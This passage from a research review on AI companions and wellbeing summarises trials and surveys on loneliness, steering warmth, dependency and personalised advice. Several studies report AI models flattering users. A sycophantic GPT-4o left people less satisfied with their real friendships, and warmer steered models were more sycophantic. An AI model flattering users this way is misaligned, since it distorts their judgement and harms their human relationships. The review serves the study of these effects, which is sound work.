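Benchmarks also lose value once developers train on them. Liu and colleagues suggest using CompanionBench's scores as a training signal, which could reduce empty warmth but would also teach models whatever its judges like. Huang and colleagues warn that someone could use their data in reverse, to make a model more engaging. They published EUDAIMONIA's opening messages in May 2026 but kept the longer conversations private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had the two lowest violation rates on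 both sets, so their developers had not merely trained them on the public messages.

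## Trials that assign people to an AI companion

More than ten thousand people have taken part in randomised trials of AI companions. Most trials that measured mood found that it improves for a while after a chat. It is much less clear whether any benefit remains after a few weeks, and the answer depends heavily on what the comparison group was doing.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence in favour of companions. In one experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Before and after, they answered the three-item UCLA loneliness questionnaire on 100-point scales. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with another person. It fell by 3 points with YouTube, a drop that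 could be due to chance, and rose by 5 points among people who did nothing.

The chatbot did about as well as a fifteen-minute conversation with a stranger from the same recruitment website, which is not what most lonely people are hoping for. The groups were small, with between 32 and 58 people in each. De Freitas and colleagues had excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question, but they got similar results when they included these people.

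A later experiment with 1,381 people is more convincing because everyone talked to GPT-4 and only its instructions differed. A caring companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a businesslike assistant reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no detectable difference. People also felt more "heard" by Jessie (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25). Jessie's advantage over the grammar chatbot was 0.50 SD, but 15 minutes with that chatbot is dull, so the 0.38 SD advantage over the assistant is a fairer estimate of what warmth adds.

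De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long version. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, and the other only answered the loneliness questions. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, or about 0.20 SD. But over the week, loneliness fell just as fast in the group without a companion. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt cared for because they were asked every day how lonely they were. The gap between the groups didn't widen from day to day, which suggests that the relief from each chat didn't build up.

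The working paper reported that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

Longer comparisons have been less favourable. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with either a companion chatbot or word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the health of their social lives, but the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. This could be a good sign if the conversations made them more interested in company, or a bad one if they wanted connection that the chatbot couldn't provide.

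Metko, writing for the newsletter BrainPost, describes an experiment that compared a chatbot with a human peer over a longer period. Both reduced negative mood, but only the people with a human peer became less lonely. When participants could continue for another week, those with a human partner were more than twice as likely to do so. A stranger who is no better than a chatbot for fifteen minutes may therefore become better with time, perhaps because the two people get to know each other.

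### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI designed their trial to find out which kinds of use are good or bad for people. For 28 days, 981 adults talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned them to talk about anything they liked, about personal matters such as what they were most grateful for, or about impersonal ones such as how history had shaped technology. All nine of the resulting groups used ChatGPT.

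Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. Fang later said that future studies could benefit from a group without AI, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*.

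The most quoted result is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use. The link with dependence was the strongest. The trial randomly assigned only the mode and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28, so the result doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely.

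If a participant's partner leaves her in the second week, she will probably be lonelier at the end of the month, and she may also talk to ChatGPT for longer in the evenings. The data would show heavy use alongside loneliness even if the chats had helped her. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for a break-up during the trial. The link between time and loneliness is therefore a correlation, even though the data came from a trial. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

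Random assignment makes the comparisons between modes more reliable, though less so than it appears. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.05 SD. They were also less dependent. These estimates compare people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, but the mode itself changed how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. At six minutes a day, the comparison matches unusually keen text users with average users of the engaging voice, which brings back some of the differences between groups that random assignment was meant to remove.

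The choice of topic also made little difference. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, by 0.03 points, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, dependence was higher with impersonal topics. This last result again relies on how long people chose to talk, but it suggests that a company can't assume its product is safe just because users mostly ask it for practical help.

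### A steering vector as a dose

If companions appeal to people because of their warmth, it would be useful to know how much warmth is too much. Researchers could write instructions for a slightly warm, a warm and a very warm chatbot, but they would have little control over how much the three differed in warmth, and users could persuade the chatbot to drop its role. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a more precise method in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

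A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues looked for a list of numbers that would make the model seek a relationship with the user when they added it to the activations. They used language models to write thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair joked, claimed feelings or showed a personal interest in the user, and the other was formal and impersonal. They then adjusted their list until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal ones more likely. The finished list is called a steering vector, and they applied it at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

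new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The trial used five values of the multiplier λ, which works like the dose of a drug: −1 (the coldest version), −0.5, 0 (the unaltered model), 0.5, and 1 (the warmest). In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and its replies stayed coherent. The dose was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models given only written instructions.

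Warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic. On standard tests of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the trial used. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomly assigned whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Comparisons between a single session and a month of sessions are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

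### Liking fell while wanting grew

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure something gives, and "wanting", the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes he no longer much enjoys.

To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate the model after every conversation. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3 points over the month and ratings of the cold versions rose by almost 4, so boredom with warmth would explain only about half of the change. People rated the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

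This is a problem for the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare replies after a short exchange. A warm model has its greatest advantage at that point, so the comparisons fail to identify a colder model that people would have grown to like.

The main measure of wanting was how strongly people agreed each Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek out AI companionship in future. People felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, although this feeling stayed stronger with the warm versions.

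Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. They were also about to finish a paid study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed, which may explain some of the sadness. Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour, by letting participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Of the participants, 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. But people who had used the warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so on average than people who had used the cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye, some of whom may just have been polite.

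Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's own trend. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose over the month while liking for the AI fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For warm versions combined with personal topics, which is closest to what an AI companion offers, the estimate is one more for every 11 people. "Dependency" is a strong word for two trends over four weeks, though, and these people may have had no problem. A larger group, 45%, both liked and wanted the AI more over time.

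Engagement, attachment and the wish for more AI companionship all peaked at a dose of around 0.5 and were lower at the maximum, where the model may have seemed to be overdoing it. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model behaved like theirs at a dose of 0.28. On this evidence, if a company made its model somewhat warmer, its users would probably become more attached to it.

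The case that those users would be better off is weaker. Before and after the month, participants filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which Kirk and colleagues combined into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health, with margins of error narrow enough that a benefit of much more than 0.1 SD is unlikely. Warm versions did improve people's mood straight after a chat, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect faded over the month too.

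People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who debated politics. They did no worse than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, though that comparison wasn't randomised. Debating policy might help a lonely person at least as much as talking about loneliness.

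### Three weeks of flattery

Cheng and colleagues found that one flattering conversation made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues tested how weeks of flattery would affect people's relationships by randomly assigning 1,364 American adults to one of four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the fourth had no AI. The researchers chose topics that made flattery risky. In some, the user was thinking of ending a friendship or had been neglecting sleep.

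At the end of the trial, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had talked to the neutral one (a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as before, so the AI seems to have changed how they felt about company but not how much of it they had. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for those who had talked to the neutral AI.

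Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this narrowing gap explains the lower satisfaction. Someone used to being understood at once may find it tiring to explain himself to his sister. Another of their experiments fits this explanation: after a single conversation with the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (0.18 SD). But the researchers didn't randomise how understood people felt, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in satisfaction. Some people may have felt let down by their friends that month for other reasons and found the AI more understanding as a result.

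The satisfaction result also needs some caution because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it in advance. Three of their four main outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral versions: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average. The fourth outcome, how much people preferred taking a personal problem to friends and family over the AI, did differ significantly. That preference was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, and people who had used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family.

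In a separate study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If a company let users vote on its companion's personality, they would probably choose the sycophantic version, even though it left people less satisfied with their friends.

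### Taking the AI's advice

An AI companion can also affect users' lives through its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The chatbot also gave advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed it.

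People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the AI suggested. Some may have said yes to please the researchers, but this is still an unusual amount of influence for one short conversation.

That influence didn't make people any happier than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, as might be expected after 20 minutes of talking about something like their marriage. The difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may already have been ready to change something.

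Between 6 and 8% of participants got clearly worse on short measures of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, and the rates were much the same whatever people had talked about. Without the control group, a journalist could have blamed the AI for these declines, and a company could have claimed credit for the participants who improved.

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the model personal details about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing at the follow-up was very slightly higher with these details than without them, but no higher than after a chat about hobbies.

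*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalisation over five days. Participants discussed their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day with a model that was given their earlier conversations, a summary of a long questionnaire about them, or no information about them. Among the 992 people analysed, closeness to the AI grew from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups. After the first session, people were less inclined to take advice from the two models designed to personalise than from the third, though the gap later narrowed.

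After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with human advisers had fallen among people whose model knew nothing about them and among those whose model remembered their conversations. It fell less in the questionnaire group, especially for experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model reciting facts from a form seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the growing closeness may come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

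### An app built for wellbeing

Most of these trials used general-purpose models with a few added instructions. There is some evidence that a tool designed to improve wellbeing can do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app with a chatbot called Sunnie. Sunnie asks users how they feel, discusses it briefly, and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting somebody. The divorced man might spend five minutes with Sunnie and then ring one of his card-playing friends.

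Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app immediately or join a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 SD. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, but faster among those with the app. They also reported a stronger sense of belonging and more resilience. Mindfulness and flourishing declined slightly among the students without the app, but not among those with it. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

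This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to build a good companion, but it is fragile. Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen outcomes, and the six that favoured the app had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A strict correction for that many tests would leave none of them significant, though it would be too harsh because the outcomes overlap. The waiting-list group had no app, so part of the difference could come from app users giving polite answers. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. De Freitas, who led the loneliness experiments and co-authored this study, advises the company and owns shares in it.

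Even if the benefit is real, the chatbot may not have caused it. The Flourish app also has breathing exercises, badges and weekly summaries. A list of good suggestions on paper might have worked just as well. A useful next trial would compare the full app with the same activities without the chatbot.

### Comparison groups, dropout and pay

These trials look less contradictory once their comparison groups are side by side.

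| Trial | Time with the AI | Compared with | Effect on loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes a day for a week | Answering a daily survey | Less lonely after chats, but no faster decline over the week |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | At least 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
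| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Other modes and topics | Very small differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No benefit from warmth |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations over three weeks | A neutral AI | Less satisfied with social contact |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes, once | A chat about hobbies | No difference after two to three weeks |
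| Cachia and colleagues | At least two days a week for six weeks | A waiting list | More positive feelings, slightly less lonely |

The clearest lasting benefit appeared in trials where the comparison group got nothing. The benefit mostly disappeared when that group got word games, a duller chatbot or a chat about hobbies. This is probably partly because any pleasant daily activity helps people a little, and partly because participants give polite answers about how they feel. Companions could still be useful, since many lonely people have nothing else to do in the evening, and for them a group that gets nothing is the right comparison.

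One large study doesn't fit this pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that half of 12,365 people held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest went about their lives as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but at the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and somewhat more depressed than the others. They also ate alone more often and saw less of their friends and family. Participants who answered politely would have made the chatbots look better, so politeness can't explain these results. If people were assigned to the groups at random, this study is the strongest evidence so far that a companion can do harm. With that many people, though, even a very small harm would show up.

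Dropout is a fairly small concern in these trials. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, 23% of the companion group left, compared with 14% of the control group. This could have made the companion look better than it was, but the results were similar when the researchers included the people who left. About 9% of participants left Kirk and colleagues' trial early, as did roughly 5% in Luettgau and colleagues' trial and 16% of the AI users in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. There was no sign that one version of the AI drove more people away than another. Cachia and colleagues had lost more than a quarter of their students by the last survey, but about equally from both groups.

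Low dropout is partly a result of pay. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour. Pay can hide boredom, because people who are paid to turn up will keep talking to a boring chatbot that an ordinary user would delete. The students who tried Flourish got course credit for completing surveys, whether or not they used the app, and only 43% of them used it on two days a week throughout, as the researchers had asked. Pay can also hide harm, because someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes to meet a study's requirements isn't giving up an evening with friends to do so.

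The trials also recruited mostly ordinary adults, few of whom were very lonely. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, and the average participant was only moderately lonely. Effects on the loneliest users could be much larger, for better or worse. But Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether flattery affected people with weaker social ties more strongly and found no sign that it did.

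None of these trials followed anyone for longer than six weeks, and many used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. They also all gave an AI to people who hadn't asked for one, so they are less useful for studying people whose routines already include a companion, such as someone who has talked to one every night for two years. Researchers can learn more about those users by taking the companion away for a while, as one experiment on AI withdrawal has done, or by studying them without changing their use.

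## Studies of people who already use AI

People who already use an AI companion differ from the newcomers in a trial. They chose it themselves, and their reasons for choosing it may affect their wellbeing as much as the conversations do. Long-term users may also have rearranged their evenings around it, and their friends may have stopped inviting them out. Newcomers are also becoming scarce as more people take up AI, so researchers will struggle to observe anyone's first month of use.

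Studies that take the AI away from existing users have a major advantage over studies that only observe them, because researchers can randomly choose who loses access.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. Because the control group also took a day off, both groups had agreed to go without AI and had some experience of doing so.

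Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt more supported (0.10 SD). In short daily surveys, the gap in time spent socialising widened as the days passed, but time spent working did not differ detectably between the groups. Mood and general wellbeing did not differ detectably either.

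Two weeks after the ban ended, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the other group. The estimated difference was smaller when the ban ended, but the p-values imply margins of error of roughly 0.09 and 0.13 SD, so the two estimates are compatible with a constant effect. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their choices (0.18 SD each), although neither difference had been significant when the ban ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such feelings take longer to change. People may also have needed to go back to AI before they noticed how much they had managed without it. The result for control over choices was on the edge of significance after a correction for multiple tests, so it needs repeating.

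The drop in loneliness is surprising because few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Zhao and colleagues think that AI replaces small exchanges that were never mainly social, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. Only about 8% directly supported the explanation, by mentioning turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI.

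When people took a break from AI, loneliness fell more among those who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer. The number of minutes they normally spent with AI each day made no difference, so a company that looked only at daily minutes would have failed to predict who gained most from the break. However, long-standing users are also early adopters, and may differ from others in ways unrelated to how long they have used ChatGPT.

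None of this shows how two weeks without his companion would affect the divorced man. He might call his card-playing friends, or he might spend the evenings with nobody to talk to.

### What the payment could do to the answers

The two-week group received a bonus of $80 for staying off AI, and the one-day group received $5.71. Both bonuses were paid at $40 a week, which is fair to participants but gives the two-week group a much stronger reason to stay in the study. Before the final survey, 14% of the two-week group left, compared with 26% of the one-day group.

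A gap like that can produce an effect out of nothing. Suppose 14 of every 100 people leave each group for unrelated reasons, and 12 more leave the one-day group because they are busy with friends. If those 12 are less lonely than average by 0.5 SD, the 74 who remain will be lonelier than average by

12 × 0.5 / 74 = 0.08 SD

This is nearly as large as the reported effect, and it would appear even if giving up AI did nothing. Zhao and colleagues kept the answers people gave before they left, and got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who left. An error this large is therefore unlikely, but weighting corrects only for differences that the surveys recorded.

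The money also gave people a reason to hide lapses. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but people who used another assistant on a phone would have gone undetected unless they admitted it. Hidden use would probably make the measured effect too small. It is harder to judge how selection affected the result. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study left out people who weren't, and they may be the most dependent on it.

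Participants also knew which group they were in. Somebody who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, and may then notice and report conversations he would otherwise have forgotten. The follow-up may show a similar bias. The two-week group reported still spending 0.43 SD less time using AI than the others, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was only 0.11 SD and could easily be due to chance. The records cover fewer people and only one product, so the two findings could both be true, but the same pattern would appear if people reported the change they hoped for.

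On the other hand, participants who were being polite should also have reported better moods, and they didn't. A future experiment could pay both groups $80 and have the control group give up something else for two weeks, such as streaming video. Both groups would then be giving something up and have some reason to expect it to help them.

### Anthropic's survey of its own users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which appeared in December, compares Claude users without changing what they do. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 of them in March and 624 of the same people in September. People rated their satisfaction with life, how capable they felt, their relationships and how well they knew themselves. Anthropic matched the answers to usage records, which covered 28 days according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？*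 (2026), a Chinese news report.

Just under 70% of respondents said their life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. On Claude's main chat service, active minutes, active days and number of conversations barely correlated with any of the four ratings, even among the heaviest users. Wellbeing did correlate with "intentionality", meaning whether people used AI on purpose or out of habit.

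| Rating | Correlation with deliberate use | Share of variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

Anthropic wrote its own questions, and the answers within each scale agreed only moderately, with reliabilities of 0.60 to 0.69. Low reliability shrinks correlations as well as effect sizes:

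observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both scales have a reliability of 0.65, an observed correlation of 0.36 implies a true correlation of about 0.55. Usage records contain much less error than ratings, so when one measure is a usage record, error in the questionnaire would shrink the correlation by only about a fifth. Poor questions therefore can't explain why the amount of use had almost no relationship with wellbeing.

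The comparison between deliberate use and amount of use is still not quite fair, because users report their own deliberate use and wellbeing, while a computer records how much they use AI. People who like to see themselves as sensible and in charge will rate themselves highly on both deliberate use and wellbeing. That raises the correlation between those two measures, but not the correlation between amount of use and wellbeing. The objection applies especially to the link with self-knowledge, because someone who says he uses AI on purpose is already claiming to understand his own decisions. Researchers could test the idea better by asking users at random moments why they had just opened the app.

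The same caution applies to what Anthropic calls resignation. People who felt most resigned to AI rated their life satisfaction almost a point lower, out of five, than those who felt least resigned, according to 凤凰网. AI may have made them less satisfied, but people who are unhappy with their lives also tend to be pessimistic about other things.

### A small fall in felt capability

Among the people who answered twice, three of the four ratings hardly changed between March and September, but felt capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The drop was largest among 18- to 24-year-olds, at 0.27 points. Faisal reports the 0.27-point drop as the fall in their overall capability score, while 凤凰网 reports it as the fall on a single question about building new skills and knowledge.

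Anthropic found that rising use did not explain the decline, since people who used Claude more in September than in March felt, if anything, slightly more capable. It also notes that many young Americans start college or a new job around September, which could make anyone feel less able for a while. A comparison group of people the same age who don't use Claude would have helped to separate this effect from any effect of Claude. Claude had also changed. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that clearly sycophantic replies had become rarer by September, and a less flattering Claude might leave people with a more modest view of their abilities.

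It's also unclear what the capability score measures. In interviews, a quarter of the youngest group said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported this did not rate their capability any lower. They may have been thinking of what they can do with Claude's help, in which case the rating could stay high while their unaided skill declined. Of the skills people said they had improved, 39% depended on having AI.

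Only 28% of the March group answered in September. If the 1,568 people who didn't answer had gained an average of just 0.04 points in capability, there would have been no overall fall:

(624 × 0.09) / 1,568 = 0.04

If the people missing from the data got worse, the true fall would be larger. Nobody knows whether they did, but they probably include people who cancelled their subscriptions because Claude did not help them.

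Anthropic also has an interest in the result. The Stetson University psychologist Christopher Ferguson pointed this out too, although he said that the results fit what he has seen himself. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, objected that Anthropic could easily have used validated questionnaires and doubted whether the results apply to other people. His first objection is strong, since the SWLS takes a minute to complete and would have allowed comparison with decades of other surveys. To its credit, the company reported a decline that it could have left out and acknowledged that the study can't establish cause.

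### Looking for emotion in usage records

OpenAI can analyze far more conversations than any survey could collect. Its *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents the company's work with the MIT Media Lab, including the trial by Fang and colleagues. In a parallel study, Jason Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Each classifier was a language model that answered a narrow question about a conversation, such as whether the user expressed loneliness, so the researchers could count emotional conversations without reading them.

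Most conversations contained no emotional cues, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the conversations that did. Very heavy users were also more likely to describe themselves in ways that suggest dependence.

An average doesn't show whether emotional use is concentrated among a few users. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages. That figure would be about the same whether every user sent two such messages in every hundred or one user in fifty sent nothing else and the others sent none. The second case would need much more attention from a safety team, so a company should report how emotional use varies between users as well as how common it is overall.

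A classifier detects what people write, which may differ from how they are doing. It could flag a novelist working on a lonely character and would probably miss a lonely widower asking how to cook for one. Phang and colleagues' survey helps by adding users' own accounts, but the two together still leave out what happens away from the screen. A user who stops mentioning his loneliness may have found company or given up talking about it.

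### Companionship on Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Of these users, 237 also shared their chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

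The share of these people who used AI for companionship depends on how it is measured. Only 11.8% chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. Among those who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship, though some of those conversations were probably role-play that meant little to the user. Even so, a company that says only a few of its customers want a companion could be undercounting them, because users may not think of themselves that way.

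People who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher wellbeing, but people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, by 0.48 on a standardised scale. That gap was 0.38 wider for each additional standard deviation (SD) of self-disclosure. Very roughly, companionship users' reported wellbeing was lower by 0.1 if they disclosed little about themselves (1 SD below average) and by 0.9 if they disclosed a lot (1 SD above).

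This evidence doesn't justify telling users to stop confiding in chatbots, because an event such as a divorce can make someone unhappier and also give them more to disclose, whatever the chatbot says. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, and they disclosed more. This fits the idea that people turn to AI to make up for company they lack.

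### Whether loneliness or the companion came first

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others start using an AI companion, and the companion has no effect on anyone.

| | Companion users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 60 | 140 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 |
| Share who are lonely | 43% | 16% |

A survey would find loneliness nearly three times as common among users, even though the companion had no effect. If the companion cured a third of its lonely users, 40 of the 140 users would still be lonely. That is 29%, well above the 16% among non-users, so a companion that helped people could look harmful in surveys like this. The same reasoning applies to a Harvard-led study that Faisal mentions, in which people who used AI daily were 30% more likely to have moderate depression.

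It is just as possible that using a companion makes people lonelier. A companion could take up time they used to spend with friends, or make friendships seem like hard work, as Ibrahim and colleagues' trial suggests. Loneliness and companion use could also reinforce each other. A lonely man might start using a companion, see less of his friends, become lonelier and use it more.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026) put both directions in the title of their 12-month study, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* Questions like theirs require researchers to survey the same people at least twice. A common approach is to estimate two equations together:

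later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier AI use + error

later AI use = c × earlier AI use + d × earlier loneliness + error

If b is positive, people who used AI more became lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonelier people went on to use AI more. Both b and d can be positive.

Even so, b can be misleading, because some people are always rather lonely and fond of technology, and one earlier survey doesn't fully capture such lasting differences. With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each person with their own average and check whether that person is lonelier than usual after a period of using the companion more than usual. Temperament and upbringing can't explain the difference, because they were the same throughout.

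Something that changes during the study, such as a user losing his job, can still affect the results. If a bad week sends someone to his companion for a few days, two surveys a year apart will probably miss it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places Folk and Dunn's study among those that associate companions with problems such as greater loneliness. Zhao and colleagues caution that observational studies like this one can't separate the effects of AI from pre-existing differences.

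### A year with Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them. They also went on to use them more for companionship and to disclose more to them. Those who had started out looking for companionship later used chatbots more intensively. An app that people try for fun may become more personal over time, but the surveys can't rule out that users who were going to grow attached anyway may have started out keener.

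The findings on wellbeing are weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction", suggests. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later (−0.03) once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use. The link ran through current use. People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the estimated effect through lost company:

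−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02

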